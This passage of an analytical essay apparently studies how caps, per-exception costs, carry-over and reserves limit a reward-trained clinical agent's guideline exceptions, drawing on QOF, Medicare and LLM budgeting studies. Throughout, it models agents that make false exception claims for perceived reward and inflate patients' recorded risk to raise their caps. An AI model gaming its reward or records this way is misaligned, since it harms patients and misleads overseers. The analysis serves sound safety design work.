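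Dumbreck and colleagues also looked for drugs that a patient's other diseases would rule out. Nearly all of these conflicts involved chronic kidney disease, which affects about 4% of patients with depression and 23% of those with heart failure. So an agent in a heart-failure clinic would need this kind of exception far more often than one treating depression.

The most quoted example is a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five chronic conditions. *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity* recounts that following every guideline would have her taking 12 drugs in 19 doses a day. *Clinical decision-making and care pathways for people with multiple long-term conditions*, a review of hospital care, describes a similar exercise in which strict adherence led to adverse outcomes. Dumbreck and colleagues warn that such invented patients, chosen for their combination of diseases, probably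 overstate the problem.

Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2015), in *Associations between exemption and survival outcomes in the UK's primary care pay-for-performance*, followed 2.46 million patients whose practices took part in the QOF. The odds of an exemption for a contraindication were about 4 times higher for patients with two conditions than for those with one, 16 times higher for those with three, and 69 times higher for those with four or more.

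Patients with four conditions are exempted more often partly because more targets apply to them. But if each condition carried an independent 5% chance of an exemption, having four would multiply the odds by only about 4. The odds of an exemption for refusing care fit this roughly, at 5 times higher for patients with four or more conditions. The odds for contraindications rose much more steeply, which suggests that the conditions or their treatments interfere with each other.

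Kontopantelis and colleagues don't report on palliative patients separately. Their closest figure is for patients who died, 41.4% of whom had been exempted from at least one target the year before, compared with 19.5% of those who survived.

None of this proves that the exemptions were justified. Among exempted patients with diabetes, 48% met the target anyway. Some doctors may have claimed exemptions too readily, but some patients may also have refused a test and later agreed to it.

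The sharpest disagreement is over care homes. Shah, Carey and colleagues, in *Quality of chronic disease care for older people in care homes*, found that doctors had exempted 34.5% of care-home residents with diabetes from every diabetes target, compared with 9.2% of similar patients in the community. They worried that this could compromise residents' care. A published reply, *High levels of QoF Exclusion rates are justified in Nursing home residents* (2011), objected that most people in nursing homes are severely disabled.

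Both sides may be partly right. Shah and colleagues studied only measures that experts consider suitable for frail older people, which weakens the objection. Residents also received less of this care even after Shah and colleagues excluded everyone with an exemption, so doctors were deviating in many cases without claiming one.

For some kinds of care, sicker patients don't need more exceptions. *Mapping quality of primary care among 0.5 million people*, a study of English patients with several conditions, found that frailer patients were more likely to receive the recommended care, especially simple checks such as blood pressure. They see their doctor more often, so the practice has more chances to do the checks. A clinic's base rate of exceptions therefore depends on which decisions its agent makes and how ill its patients are.

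### Telling real differences from chance

Two clinics with identical populations will still have different numbers of justified cases in any one quarter. If each of n decisions has an independent chance p of being one, the standard deviation of the count is

√(n·p·(1 − p))

With 1,000 decisions and a base rate of 6%, the average is 60 and the standard deviation is about 7.5, or roughly 13% of the average. With 100 decisions, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.4, or roughly 40% of the average.

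A cap proportional to clinic size therefore tends to block a larger share of justified exceptions at small clinics. Suppose the developer allows claims on 8% of decisions, somewhat above the 6% base rate. Justified cases will exceed the cap in fewer than 1% of quarters at the larger clinic (more than 80 cases) and in about 15% at the smaller one (more than 8). If the developer allows exactly 6%, the cap will block about 5% of justified exceptions at the larger clinic and 16% at the smaller because of chance variation, even if the agent never makes a false claim.

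The developer could give small clinics a higher cap relative to their average. To keep the risk of exceeding the cap below 1%, the larger clinic needs a cap of 78 and the smaller one a cap of 12, which is twice its average. But the invented clinic's agent would use most of the extra exceptions on false claims. In a clinic a tenth of the size, with 2 justified cases of each kind and 14 tempting false ones, a cap of 12 would let through 8 false claims and give a total of 4, compared with 28 under a cap of 4.

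Small numbers also make it hard to recognise a clinic that really is different. If reviewers find 90 justified cases in 1,000 decisions, the count is 4 standard deviations above what a 6% base rate predicts, and the developer can safely raise the cap. Finding 9 in 100 is only about 1.3 standard deviations above, which often happens by chance. The small clinic would need about 250 decisions before a true rate of 9% would be expected to put its count 2 standard deviations above the prediction.

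The formula probably understates the variation, because justified exceptions cluster. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* points out that a patient excepted from the cholesterol target for one disease is likely to be excepted from the cholesterol targets for others. If exceptions always came in groups of three, the larger clinic's standard deviation would rise from 7.5 to 13.

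### Weitzman's comparison

Economists have a standard way of deciding between a price and a quantity when the regulator can't see local conditions. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a planner who wants a firm to produce something, such as cleaner air, but doesn't know exactly what it will cost the firm. The planner can either offer a price and let the firm choose how much to produce, or order a fixed amount. With full information the two come to the same thing. Without it, the advantage of the price is approximately

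Δ = σ²·B″ / (2·C″²) + σ² / (2·C″)

Here σ² is the variance of the firm's marginal cost, which measures how far the cost of one more unit may differ from the planner's estimate. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with output. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes with output, and it is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the last. A price is better when Δ is positive, that is, when C″ is larger than the absolute value of B″.

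For a clinical agent, the thing produced is restraint, or exceptions not claimed. The cost of restraint is the perceived gain that the agent gives up. The benefit is avoiding harm that the agent's reward leaves out. The three terms then mean the following:

- C″ is how quickly the perceived gain falls as the agent works down its list from the most valuable exception to the least.
- B″ is how quickly the left-out harm of one more claim grows as claims pile up.
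- σ² is how much the perceived gain at a given place on the list varies in ways the developer can't see. The 40th claim looks worth 10 points at the referral clinic, 4 at the original one and 2 at the healthy one.

Suppose the perceived gain falls by 0.1 points with each claim and varies between clinics with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a false claim does the same harm however many others there are, B″ is 0 and the price is better than the cap by 4 / 0.2, or 20 points a quarter. This is roughly true of the invented clinics, where each false claim harms its own patient by 3 points.

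Suppose instead that the harm grows quickly, perhaps because a hospital's reviewers can check only 40 claims a quarter and miss dangerous ones after that. If B″ is −0.2, Δ falls to −20 and the cap is better. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering that number is better than offering a price for flights, which might bring too few.

### Where a clinic departs from the model

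Weitzman assumes that the firm knows its own costs, while an agent can be wrong about what an exception is worth. This matters a great deal, because a mistaken rise in perceived gain also raises the left-out harm. In a footnote, Weitzman shows that a quantity gains ground when costs and benefits rise together like this. Split the variance σ² into a part N that comes from real differences in patients' needs and an independent part M that comes from the agent's misjudgements. If B″ is 0, the corrected formula reduces to

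Δ = (N − M) / (2·C″)

A per-exception cost is better when clinics differ mainly in what their patients need, and a cap is better when they differ mainly in how much the agent overrates its claims. Doubling the justified cases at the referral clinic increases N. If false claims there also looked worth 3.5 points, as in the earlier example of slower tests, the total at a per-exception cost of 3 would fall from 560 to 140, while a cap of 80 would keep it at 560. A developer who doesn't know which difference is larger has no strong reason to prefer either limit.

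The formula also relies on smooth curves, but the clinic's list of exceptions has long flat stretches. Weitzman warns that when marginal cost is nearly flat, a small error in the price produces far too much or far too little. The jump in claims at a price of 2, where all 140 false claims appear at once, is an extreme case, and a cap produces no such jump.

Having many clinics strengthens the case for a price per exception over a cap. Weitzman shows that the advantage of a price grows with the number of producers if their costs vary independently, because a single price moves production to wherever it is cheapest. Similarly, a single price per exception lets the referral clinic claim more exceptions and the healthy clinic fewer, without anyone classifying the clinics. This advantage disappears if every clinic's needs move together, as they might in a flu epidemic. If separate hospital groups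 set their own limits, the original test still seems to apply to each group. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, reaches that result for regulators who respond to one another's choices, provided their uncertainties are independent.

### Scaling the cap to patients' risk

A developer who prefers caps can set a separate one for each clinic. A cap of 80 at the referral clinic and 20 at the clinic with healthy patients gives the same 700 points as the per-exception cost. Separate caps require a measured base rate for each clinic, and one estimated from last year's reviews will be out of date if the patients change. The developer could instead predict each clinic's need for exceptions from its patients' ages and recorded diagnoses, as insurers do when they adjust payments for risk.

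The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to record the diagnoses. The best-measured example is Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers a fixed sum for each older person they cover. The government pays more for people with more serious recorded diagnoses, so that insurers won't avoid them. Diagnoses have little effect on payment in traditional Medicare, so researchers can use it as a comparison. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) found that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare.

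UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), a summary of the working paper, reports that scores were highest at insurers most closely integrated with doctors, such as those that doctors own. An agent that writes the patient's record and gets its cap from that record is even more closely integrated.

The size of the effect today is disputed. *Medicare Payment Advisory Commission Releases Report to Congress on Medicare Payment Policy* (MedPAC, 2026) estimates that private plans' scores will be about 4% too high in 2026, even after an official correction. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for an industry group, cites a figure of 1.5% to 2% from an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare. An industry group has an obvious interest in the lower figure, but even that figure means the scores are too high.

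Inflation on this scale would do limited damage to a cap. If the original clinic's agent raised its patients' risk scores by 16%, its cap would rise from 40 to 46, and the six extra false claims would lower the total from 280 to 262. Using a cap of 40 at the healthy clinic does more damage than that. However, insurers have to worry about audits and prosecution, while an agent in training may find that it can inflate scores by much more than 16%.

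Michael Geruso proposed giving less weight in the formula to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. MedPAC attributes part of the recent fall in its estimate of overpayment to a new risk model designed to reduce differences in coding. For a clinical agent, this would mean basing the cap on laboratory results, age and diagnoses that a human clinician recorded before the agent saw the patient. But frailty and short life expectancy, which are among the best reasons to depart from a guideline, are matters of judgement.

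A cap based on patients' diagnoses can be too generous even when the diagnoses are recorded honestly. MedPAC estimates that private Medicare plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, and that this raises payments by about 11%, more than it attributes to how the plans record diagnoses. A clinic's patients can likewise need fewer exceptions than their diagnoses suggest, and the agent will then use the spare exceptions for false claims.

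### Sharing a cap between clinics

Pooling avoids the need to predict each clinic's share. Suppose the referral clinic and the healthy clinic have a joint cap of 80 claims instead of 40 each. An agent that serves both and knows all their cases would use the 80 claims on 50 large and 30 medium exceptions, for a total of 620, compared with 480 under separate caps.

Pooling also reduces the effect of chance. Ten small clinics with 100 decisions each would need caps of 12 claims, or 120 in all, to keep each clinic's risk of exceeding its cap below 1%. A shared cap of 78 claims would be enough if the clinics' needs varied independently.

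Sharing a pool of claims becomes a problem when each clinic has its own agent, rewarded only for that clinic's patients, because an agent then loses little by using a claim that another clinic needs more. If both agents claimed whenever they perceived a gain, and patients arrived in random order, about 52 of the 80 shared claims would be false and the total would average about −17. Somebody would have to ration the pool or impose a per-exception cost on each clinic.

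*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* also raises a theoretical objection to a shared cap. It extends Weitzman's analysis to permits that firms can trade, which resemble a shared cap. When the benefits of controlling each good are independent, tradable permits are never the best choice among prices, fixed quantities and tradable quantities. Exceptions at different clinics are fairly independent, since claims in one town don't change the harm from a false claim in another. A price should therefore work better than a pool if the harm from each extra claim is roughly constant, and separate caps should work better if it rises steeply within each clinic. A pool makes more sense when the clinics share a resource, such as one team of reviewers.

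### Caps by condition, by patient and by task

Separate caps for each condition would adjust automatically to a clinic's mix of diseases. Need seems to vary by disease. Kontopantelis and colleagues found that 46.2% of patients with heart failure had at least one exemption in a year, compared with 16.5% of those with depression. But splitting 1,000 decisions into ten groups of 100 makes each group's exception rate as vulnerable to chance as a small clinic's. Separate caps also encourage the same mislabelling as separate quotas for each kind of exception. And the patients who most need exceptions have several conditions, so no single disease's cap fits them.

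For dying patients, it may be better to count exceptions per patient than per decision. The QOF lets a practice exclude someone with a terminal illness or extreme frailty from all the targets for a disease at once. An agent that had to claim each deviation separately could use 36 of its 40 exceptions on three such patients with 12 deviations each. The clinic could instead count each patient as one exception if a human clinician had recorded the prognosis.

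Developers of tool-using agents have tried a finer adjustment, in which the allowance depends on the task. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained small language models to carry out requests in 20 simulated services, including banking, email and travel booking. If a task needs n tool calls, the agent may make up to

B = n + ⌈β·n⌉

calls without penalty, where the brackets mean rounding up. With β at 0.5, a task that needs 4 calls has an allowance of 6. Beyond the allowance, the reward falls in proportion to (calls − B) / B. This combines a cap with a price, since the first calls are free and later ones cost something.

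When Abdelaziz and colleagues set β to 0, one model's score fell from 29.0 to 22.4 on a test of multi-step tool use and from 28.6 to 25.5 on simulated customer service. Setting β to 0 removed the slack from the allowance, but the allowance still equaled n and so still adapted to the task. Abdelaziz and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence for an adaptive allowance, though they didn't test a fixed allowance for all tasks. On the multi-step test, the model also scored lower with the tight allowance than with no penalty for extra calls (25.0).

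The drop may be partly noise. Changing the model that generated the training data lowered the same multi-step score by 6.4 points, and Abdelaziz and colleagues describe those results as within noise. Still, an agent with no room for error could plausibly become too cautious to explore.

The same slack would be too generous for exceptions, because a false claim can hurt a patient, while an unnecessary tool call usually wastes a little time. Allowing the original clinic its 60 justified exceptions plus half as many again would give the agent 90 free claims, 50 of them false, for a total of 130.

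Setting the allowance also requires knowing n. Abdelaziz and colleagues know it because they generated each task together with its correct sequence of calls. A developer could similarly create simulated patients, specify which deviations are justified for each, and train an agent with an allowance that rises with the patient's complexity. For real patients, the developer would have to estimate n from the record, which again gives the agent a reason to make patients look more complicated than they are.

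## Running out of exceptions before the period ends

Under a cap of 40, the invented clinic's agent scores −24 instead of 280 if it claims an exception whenever it perceives a gain, without planning ahead. If the cases arrive evenly, it perceives a gain in 20 of every 100 decisions, so it makes its 40th claim at about the 200th decision, less than three weeks into the quarter.

By then the agent has claimed exceptions for only 4 of the 20 patients with large gains. It has to follow the guideline for the remaining 800 decisions, which include the other 16 patients.

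### When to save an exception

An agent that plans ahead claims an exception only when the perceived gain g exceeds the shadow price. To include the time left in that rule, let V(b, t) be the reward the agent can expect from exceptions over the next t cases if it has b exceptions left. It should then claim when

g > V(b, t) − V(b − 1, t)

The agent can calculate V by working backwards from the end of the period, when an unused exception is worth nothing. For earlier points,

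V(b, t) = average of max(g + V(b − 1, t − 1), V(b, t − 1))

where the average is over the possible gains of the next patient.

Bray (2019), in *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations*, uses this equation for an employer who interviews applicants one at a time, has several posts to fill, and must accept or reject each applicant on the spot. Bray assumes that ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Take the same assumption for gains, and suppose the agent has one exception and three patients to come:

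- For the third patient, the threshold is 0, because the exception is about to expire. The average gain is 0.5.
- For the second, the threshold is 0.5, which is what the agent expects if it waits. Half the time the gain is above 0.5 and averages 0.75, and otherwise the agent waits, so an exception is worth (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625, at this point.
- For the first, the threshold is therefore 0.625.

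This plan earns 0.695 on average, compared with 0.5 for using the exception on the first patient and 0.75 for an agent that could see all three patients in advance.

A patient who would gain 0.55 is refused an exception if they come first but gets one if they come third and one is still available. Treating identical patients differently by date is part of the agent's best plan. Under a flat cost per exception, the threshold for granting one would be the same every day.

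The threshold also falls when the agent has more exceptions left. With two exceptions for three patients, it starts at 0.375 instead of 0.625. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (Vora, Grussing and colleagues, 2023) similarly proves that, in a simplified maintenance problem, each extra repair in the budget adds no more value than the one before.

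### How close a planner can get

The full calculation is long for 1,000 decisions, but a simple rule does nearly as well. The policy in Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, uses an exception on a case when the ratio of exceptions left to cases left is above the share of more valuable cases plus half the share of cases of the same type.

In the clinic, large exceptions are 2% of decisions and medium ones another 2%, so the agent should claim a medium exception while the ratio of exceptions left to decisions left is above 3%. The ratio starts at 4%. Suppose the first half of the quarter is busy and the agent uses 26 exceptions. It has 14 left for 500 decisions, a ratio of 2.8%, so it stops claiming exceptions for medium patients, who miss out only because of when they arrived. After about 100 more decisions and two more large exceptions, it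 has 12 left for 400, which is 3%, and medium patients begin to qualify again.

Arlotto and Gurvich measure how far this policy falls short of choosing with full knowledge of every case. If gains come in a fixed set of sizes, the average shortfall stays below a constant, however many cases there are and whatever the budget. For plans that don't adjust to what has already happened, the shortfall generally grows with the square root of the number of cases, because they tend to accept too many early cases and run out of budget.

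With gains spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bray finds that the best plan's shortfall does grow, but very slowly. For n cases it is less than log(n + 1) / 8, so it is under 0.87 for 1,000 cases. The best 40 of those 1,000 cases would be worth about 39 together, so a good planner loses at most a little over 2% by not knowing which patients will come.

Like Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem, both results assume independent patients and known frequencies, so a flu season would upset them too.

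### Why discounting leads to early spending

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, commonly by a factor of 0.99 per step. If each decision is one step, 10 points that arrive 200 decisions from now are valued at 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 1.3 points.

The clinic's 40 exceptions last about 200 decisions even if the agent claims one at every opportunity. Because the agent discounts future reward, the last exception is worth at most about 1.3 points at the start of the quarter, while a false claim looks worth 2 points immediately. The agent therefore makes false claims from the first day, even though it plans perfectly for its discounted reward.

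The effect is stronger if the discount applies to each question and test. With 20 steps per patient, 10 points count as just 1.3 after ten patients. The simplest fix is not to discount within the period, which is possible because the period has a fixed end. A factor of 0.9999 per decision would also work, since 10 points at the end of the quarter would still count as 9 at the start.

### Do language-model agents save?

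The test in *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) comes closest to saving exceptions across patients. An agent sees a stream of 60 tasks drawn from eight kinds and can commit to only three of them. A commitment earns a point for the current task and for every later task of the same kind. Three kinds are common and five are rare, but the agent doesn't know which, so in these streams it does best to wait until a kind comes up again before committing to it.

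In one version, the tasks were coloured balls, and the agent replied "keep" or "pass". In another, they were maths problems, and committing meant writing a script that solved problems of that kind. The kinds appeared in the same order in both versions. Four Anthropic and OpenAI models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saved their commitments well with the balls, making 4% to 28% of them the first time a kind appeared. With the scripts, the models made 88% to 100% of their commitments the first time a kind appeared.

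Wang and Xu also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to save commitments in the ball game. Its share of first-sight commitments fell from 74% to 6%, but training made no detectable difference on maths problems. The OpenAI models ran with their reasoning turned off, and newer models may be better at saving commitments. Even so, a developer should test whether a clinical agent saves exceptions when treating simulated patients, because good performance in an abstract exercise may not carry over. Wang and Xu suggest that one agent could decide when to commit and another write the script. A clinic could similarly have a separate model decide whether a case is worth an exception.

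Models can also use too much of their budget early when they see all the tasks at once. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems in random order, with a single budget for the whole set. Without tools, all six models in the main comparison did worse on the last problem than on the first, under both a tight and a looser budget. Under the tight budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, compared with an equal share of about 17%.

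Wang, Ma and colleagues then tried a pacing rule that required three models with tools to look at every problem before putting more effort into any of them. It improved programming scores for all three models but had mixed effects in maths and abstract reasoning. The researchers think it helped with programming because tests show early which problems deserve more effort. A clinical agent rarely gets such quick feedback on whether a deviation was right.

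Agents in other studies also took too little account of their budgets. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its budget was 30 or 100. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues found that five frontier agents were too optimistic and kept using their budgets on tasks they were unlikely to finish, although training helped.

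### Doctors and hospices near a limit

Germany's public health insurers pay doctors full price for most services only up to an individual threshold that resets every quarter. The price drops sharply above that threshold. In Hamburg in early 2013, GPs received 4.94% of the normal price for the extra services, and specialists received 6.61%.

Himmel and Schneider (2017), in *Ambulatory Care at the End of a Billing Period*, studied claims from an insurer with about nine million members in 2013 and 2014. They compared the end of each quarter with the third to sixth weeks of the next, adjusting for weekdays and holidays. In the last two weeks of a quarter, services subject to the threshold fell by 8.71% (for GPs) to 14.15% (for dermatologists) of their average level. A smaller drop began two weeks earlier.

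Specialists cut services that always earn full price much less than capped services, which suggests that the threshold caused most of their reduction. The GP figures are weaker evidence about thresholds because GPs cut both kinds of service about equally and also receive a lump sum per patient per quarter, which gives them a separate reason to postpone follow-up visits. Their capped services rose 7.11% above the average level at the start of the next quarter.

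Some patients seem to have looked for care elsewhere. Use of the emergency service run by doctors' associations was 19.37% above its usual level in the third and fourth weeks before the quarter ended, and 10.56% above in the last two weeks. Himmel and Schneider suggest that use peaked early because patients who called then faced the longest wait for an appointment. Hospital emergency room visits and ambulance call-outs didn't rise, so the extra cases were probably not severe.

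Medicare pays US hospices a fixed amount per patient per day but caps each hospice's average yearly revenue per patient. The cap was $32,487 in 2023, and hospices must repay anything above it. A hospice that expects to exceed the cap can lower its average by enrolling new patients late in the year. It can also discharge patients who are still alive, since it would have to repay what it earns from keeping them.

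*Provider payment incentives* (Coe and Rosenkranz, 2024) used Medicare hospice claims from 2001 to 2018 to study how hospices respond to an annual payment cap. Because hospices that exceed the cap differ from others in many ways, and enrolment varies with the season, the study compared how the two groups changed as one financial year ended and the next began. In the last quarter of the year, hospices on course to exceed the cap raised live discharges by 4.3% and enrolment by 5.8%, relative to the others. In the first week of the new year, their enrolment fell by 13.9%.

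The effects were small in absolute terms, at about 0.37 extra live discharges and 1.54 extra enrolments per hospice per year. Hospices that went over the cap still owed Medicare about $500,000 on average. *Do Live Discharge Rates Increase as Hospices Approach Their Medicare Aggregate Payment Caps?* (Dolin, Silberman and colleagues, 2018) used monthly claims from 2012 and 2013 and also found that live discharges rose as hospices neared the cap.

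The German and American rules limit payment, not exceptions. A German doctor past the threshold can still treat a patient for little money, and many probably do so out of duty. But an agent that has used its cap can't claim another exception, so care could fall much more sharply. The studies still show that a deadline can change care before the limit is reached, and that some patients are worse off as a result.

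The hospice case also shows a weakness of caps that depend on an average. If a clinic caps exceptions at 4% of decisions instead of at a fixed 40, its agent can gain another exception by recording 25 more routine decisions, perhaps by splitting one decision into several. The developer should fix the number in advance or count patients instead of decisions.

### GPs at the end of the year

British GPs have no cap on exception reporting, but their scores for the payment scheme depend on where they stand at the end of the financial year. Campbell, Hannon and Lester interviewed 24 GPs, 20 practice managers, 13 nurses and nine other staff at 27 practices for *Exception reporting in the quality and outcomes framework*. Most of the GPs said they paid more attention to exception reporting towards the end of the year. Some did so to bring the records up to date. Others checked whether the practice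 had missed a target and, if so, looked for patients they could exempt.

One GP described the reverse. The practice had already met its blood pressure targets, so nobody checked which of the remaining patients were already on the most treatment they could take. The number of exceptions therefore depended partly on how many the practice needed for its score. Interviews can't show how common this was. Staff may also have played down their own gaming, though two admitted to occasional inappropriate exceptions.

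A deadline can cause a late rush of exceptions even without a cap. GPs can also exempt a patient long after deciding on treatment, which makes it easier to choose exceptions to fit a target. A clinical agent should have to claim an exception when it makes the decision and should not be able to add one later.

### Using up what is left

An agent that saves its exceptions well can end the quarter with too many. Suppose the clinic's agent has 10 left and 50 decisions to go. About 10 of those decisions will look worth an exception, so the agent has no reason to save any. It uses three on justified deviations (one large, one medium and one small) and seven on false claims, for a true total of −6. If it had claimed only the large and medium deviations and let the other eight exceptions expire, the total would have been 14.

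Government departments face a similar incentive when their budgets expire. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US federal procurement spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and that IT projects bought at the end of the year received substantially lower quality ratings. Officials may also fear that leaving money unspent will lead to a smaller budget next year. An agent would have a similar concern only if the developer lowered its cap after exceptions went unused.

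Using up leftover exceptions can cancel the benefit of careful planning. Suppose the number of large and medium exceptions the clinic needs varies randomly around 40, with a standard deviation of about 6. An agent that claims only for those patients until the cap runs out runs short in about 46% of quarters. It misses about 2.5 exceptions a quarter on average, and the true total averages 263.

An agent that could foresee the whole quarter would give up only medium exceptions when it ran short. In quiet quarters, it would use its spare exceptions on false claims. It would believe it gained 275 on average, but the true total would still be 263, because the harm from the false claims would offset its better choices in busy quarters.

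Raising the cap doesn't solve this. With a cap of 50, the agent would run out of exceptions in only about 5% of quarters, but it would make about ten false claims in a typical quarter, and the true total would fall to about 249.

### Carrying exceptions over

The developer could let unused exceptions carry over to the next quarter. In the clinic, an agent that plans well would value one more exception next quarter at 4 points if that quarter is busy and 2 if it isn't, which averages to about 2.9. It would perceive a gain of only 2 points from a false claim now, so it saves the exception.

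In an earlier version of their paper (2013), Liebman and Mahoney estimated that letting departments carry unspent funds into the next year would raise the value of spending by up to 13%, and that allowing partial carryover could achieve much of this gain. One federal agency that could already carry over money for IT projects had no year-end rush or drop in quality, though a single agency is thin evidence.

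Carry-over works badly where the cap is too high. The clinic with a healthy population needs only 20 large and medium exceptions a quarter, so a cap of 40 leaves 20 spare. After a year, its agent could have 80 saved exceptions. If it then started making false claims, it could make far more in one quarter than the cap was meant to allow. Limiting the savings to perhaps 10 exceptions would prevent this and still cover most busy quarters.

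Liebman and Mahoney also say that carry-over gives Congress less control and may let officials put off spending, according to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth. They add that Congress should promise not to take the saved money or cut later budgets to make up for it. A developer would have to make the same commitment about unused exceptions, because if each one lowered the next cap, the agent would learn to use them all.

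### Rolling windows and shorter periods

A rolling window allows at most 40 claims in any 1,000 consecutive decisions. It has no reset date, so the agent has no deadline for using unused claims. It also prevents a burst of 80 claims, 40 at the end of one quarter and 40 at the start of the next.

But a rolling window doesn't make the agent save exceptions for later. An agent that claims at every opportunity would still use its 40 exceptions in the first 200 decisions and then have none for the next 800. As the early claims dropped out of the window, it would make another 40 between decisions 1,001 and 1,200. A genuine surge in need would also leave the clinic short of exceptions for a long time after.

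Himmel and Schneider suggest shorter billing periods for German doctors, so that none of them spends long above the threshold. They warn that this would make doctors more sensitive to chance, and the effect would be considerable in the clinic. Splitting the quarter into ten periods of 100 decisions, each with a cap of 4, would block about 7.7 large and medium exceptions a quarter instead of 2.5. The careful agent's total would fall from 263 to about 226. The agent that doesn't plan would still average −24, because it would make the same mix of claims. However, no patient would have to wait a whole quarter for the next reset.

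They also suggest staggering the periods so that neighbouring practices don't cut back at the same time. This works only if patients can easily switch practices, which Himmel and Schneider think is more realistic for specialists than for GPs. They recommend larger practices with several specialties as well, where doctors can usually pool their thresholds. In those practices, specialists' capped services fell by no more than 5% at the end of the quarter.

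### Keeping a reserve for emergencies

A reserve helps even an agent that doesn't plan. Suppose the clinic sets aside 20 of its 40 exceptions for patients who would gain a lot from one, such as those facing a severe allergic reaction. The agent uses the other 20 in the first 111 decisions or so, mostly on false claims. It can still make all 20 of the high-gain exceptions, so the total rises from −24 to about 164.

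As with exemptions for mandatory exceptions, somebody has to define an emergency in a way the agent can't fake. A reserve at least limits the damage from faked emergencies, because its size is fixed.

A fixed reserve can also run out. The number of large exceptions varies by chance, and covering them in 99% of quarters would take a reserve of about 31. That would leave only 9 exceptions for everyone else, and in most quarters many of the 31 would go unused. A smaller reserve is more practical if the agent can pass an urgent case to a clinician once the reserve runs out, though that takes up the clinician's time.

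### A price that rises with use

The developer can also raise the per-exception cost as the agent uses up the cap. Airlines and other businesses that sell limited capacity do something similar with bid prices. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) describes a bid price as what a business gives up by using capacity now instead of keeping it for later customers, and applies the idea to spending on language model calls.

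The ideal price for an exception is its shadow price, which the developer could estimate from simulated patients and update after every decision. The agent would only need to compare the current patient's gain with the current price, so the developer wouldn't have to rely on a language-model agent to save exceptions. But an exception is worth little to the agent near the end of the quarter, so the price would fall towards zero and let in false claims. A minimum price of 3 would keep them out.

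In a cruder version, the agent loses 3 points for each of the first 40 claims and 6 for each later one. The agent never makes a false claim, and in a busy quarter it can still claim for patients with large gains after the 40th claim. The true total averages about 275, compared with 263 for the careful agent under a hard cap, even though this agent doesn't plan.

Using two costs also helps if the developer has underestimated how attractive false claims are. If a false claim looks worth 3.5 points, a flat cost of 3 gives a total of −140. With the second, higher cost, the agent stops making false claims after its 40th exception but keeps claiming the large exceptions, and the total is about 124.

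Under a rising per-exception cost, patients who arrive late in a busy quarter face a higher threshold than identical patients who came earlier, and the developer loses the guarantee that claims will stay below a fixed number. If false claims look worth 12 points, neither per-exception cost deters them, and the agent makes all 140. A hard ceiling of 60 claims would limit that damage and would almost never block a large exception in a normal quarter.

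## When legitimate deviations are suppressed

At a per-exception cost of 3, the agent in the invented clinic stops making its 20 small justified deviations, and patients lose 20 points. A developer can plan for that loss. But an agent may also fail to claim exceptions for patients who would gain far more than the cost, because it stopped claiming them early in training, before it had learned which patients need them.

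### Two causes of suppression

The first cause is the threshold rule, under which the agent drops a justified deviation if its perceived gain is below the cost. If the agent judges gains correctly, the dropped deviations are the least beneficial ones. At a cost of 3, the clinic loses a third of its justified deviations but only 7% of their total benefit.

The second cause arises in training. Suppose the clinic's agent starts by claiming exceptions on a random 10% of decisions, before it can tell one kind of patient from another. In 1,000 decisions it makes about 100 claims, including two for patients with a large gain and two for patients with a medium gain. The other 96 gain less than the per-exception cost, and the average claim loses 2.42 points. Training therefore makes claims rarer for all patients, including those who need them.

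As claims become rarer, training is less likely to correct an agent that wrongly avoids them. Many training methods have the agent attempt each case several times and reinforce the attempts that score best. With eight attempts per case, an agent that claims 10% of the time makes at least one claim in 57% of cases. That falls to 8% if it claims 1% of the time, and to below 1% if it claims 0.1% of the time. When none of the eight attempts includes a claim, comparing them can't show that a claim would have helped.

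A capable language model already knows that an allergy is a reason to depart from a guideline, so it will probably keep claiming exceptions for allergies. The risk of suppression is greater for obscure reasons, such as a symptom caused by one of the patient's other drugs.

The two causes need different remedies. If the developer lowers the cost and continues training, deviations that were too small to be worth claiming should return. An agent that has stopped trying claims may not change, because it never encounters the lower cost. A cap is less likely to cause this problem, since the first claims in each period carry no cost, but once the cap is reached, even large exceptions are denied.

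### How an agent can abandon a useful action

In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. It could write code to crop a picture, read small text with a separate program, or count objects. When the reward depended only on the outcome, the number of tool calls fell to zero while the reward kept rising, even though the tools were useful. The model stopped using them because a call could fail, which made answering directly safer.

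The tools were still useful. With a different training method, the same starting model learned to use them selectively and improved on all seven main benchmarks, including a rise from 77.5 to 85.9 on a high-resolution image test. That method also changed the examples the model learned from, so the improvement doesn't measure exactly how much performance the first agent lost.

Mao and colleagues tried an obvious fix, rewarding the agent for using tools, with a bonus of 0.2 for every correct answer that involved one. The model performed more pointless operations, such as rotating images that didn't need rotating, and its average accuracy fell.

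They then restricted the bonus to questions where tools helped. The model attempted each question 16 times without tools. If it was right at most eight times, it made eight more attempts with tools available. A question earned a bonus of 0.5 if at least two of those eight attempts succeeded with a tool and at most one succeeded without. It earned 0.2 if exactly one succeeded with a tool. About 60% of the 24,921 training questions had a bonus.

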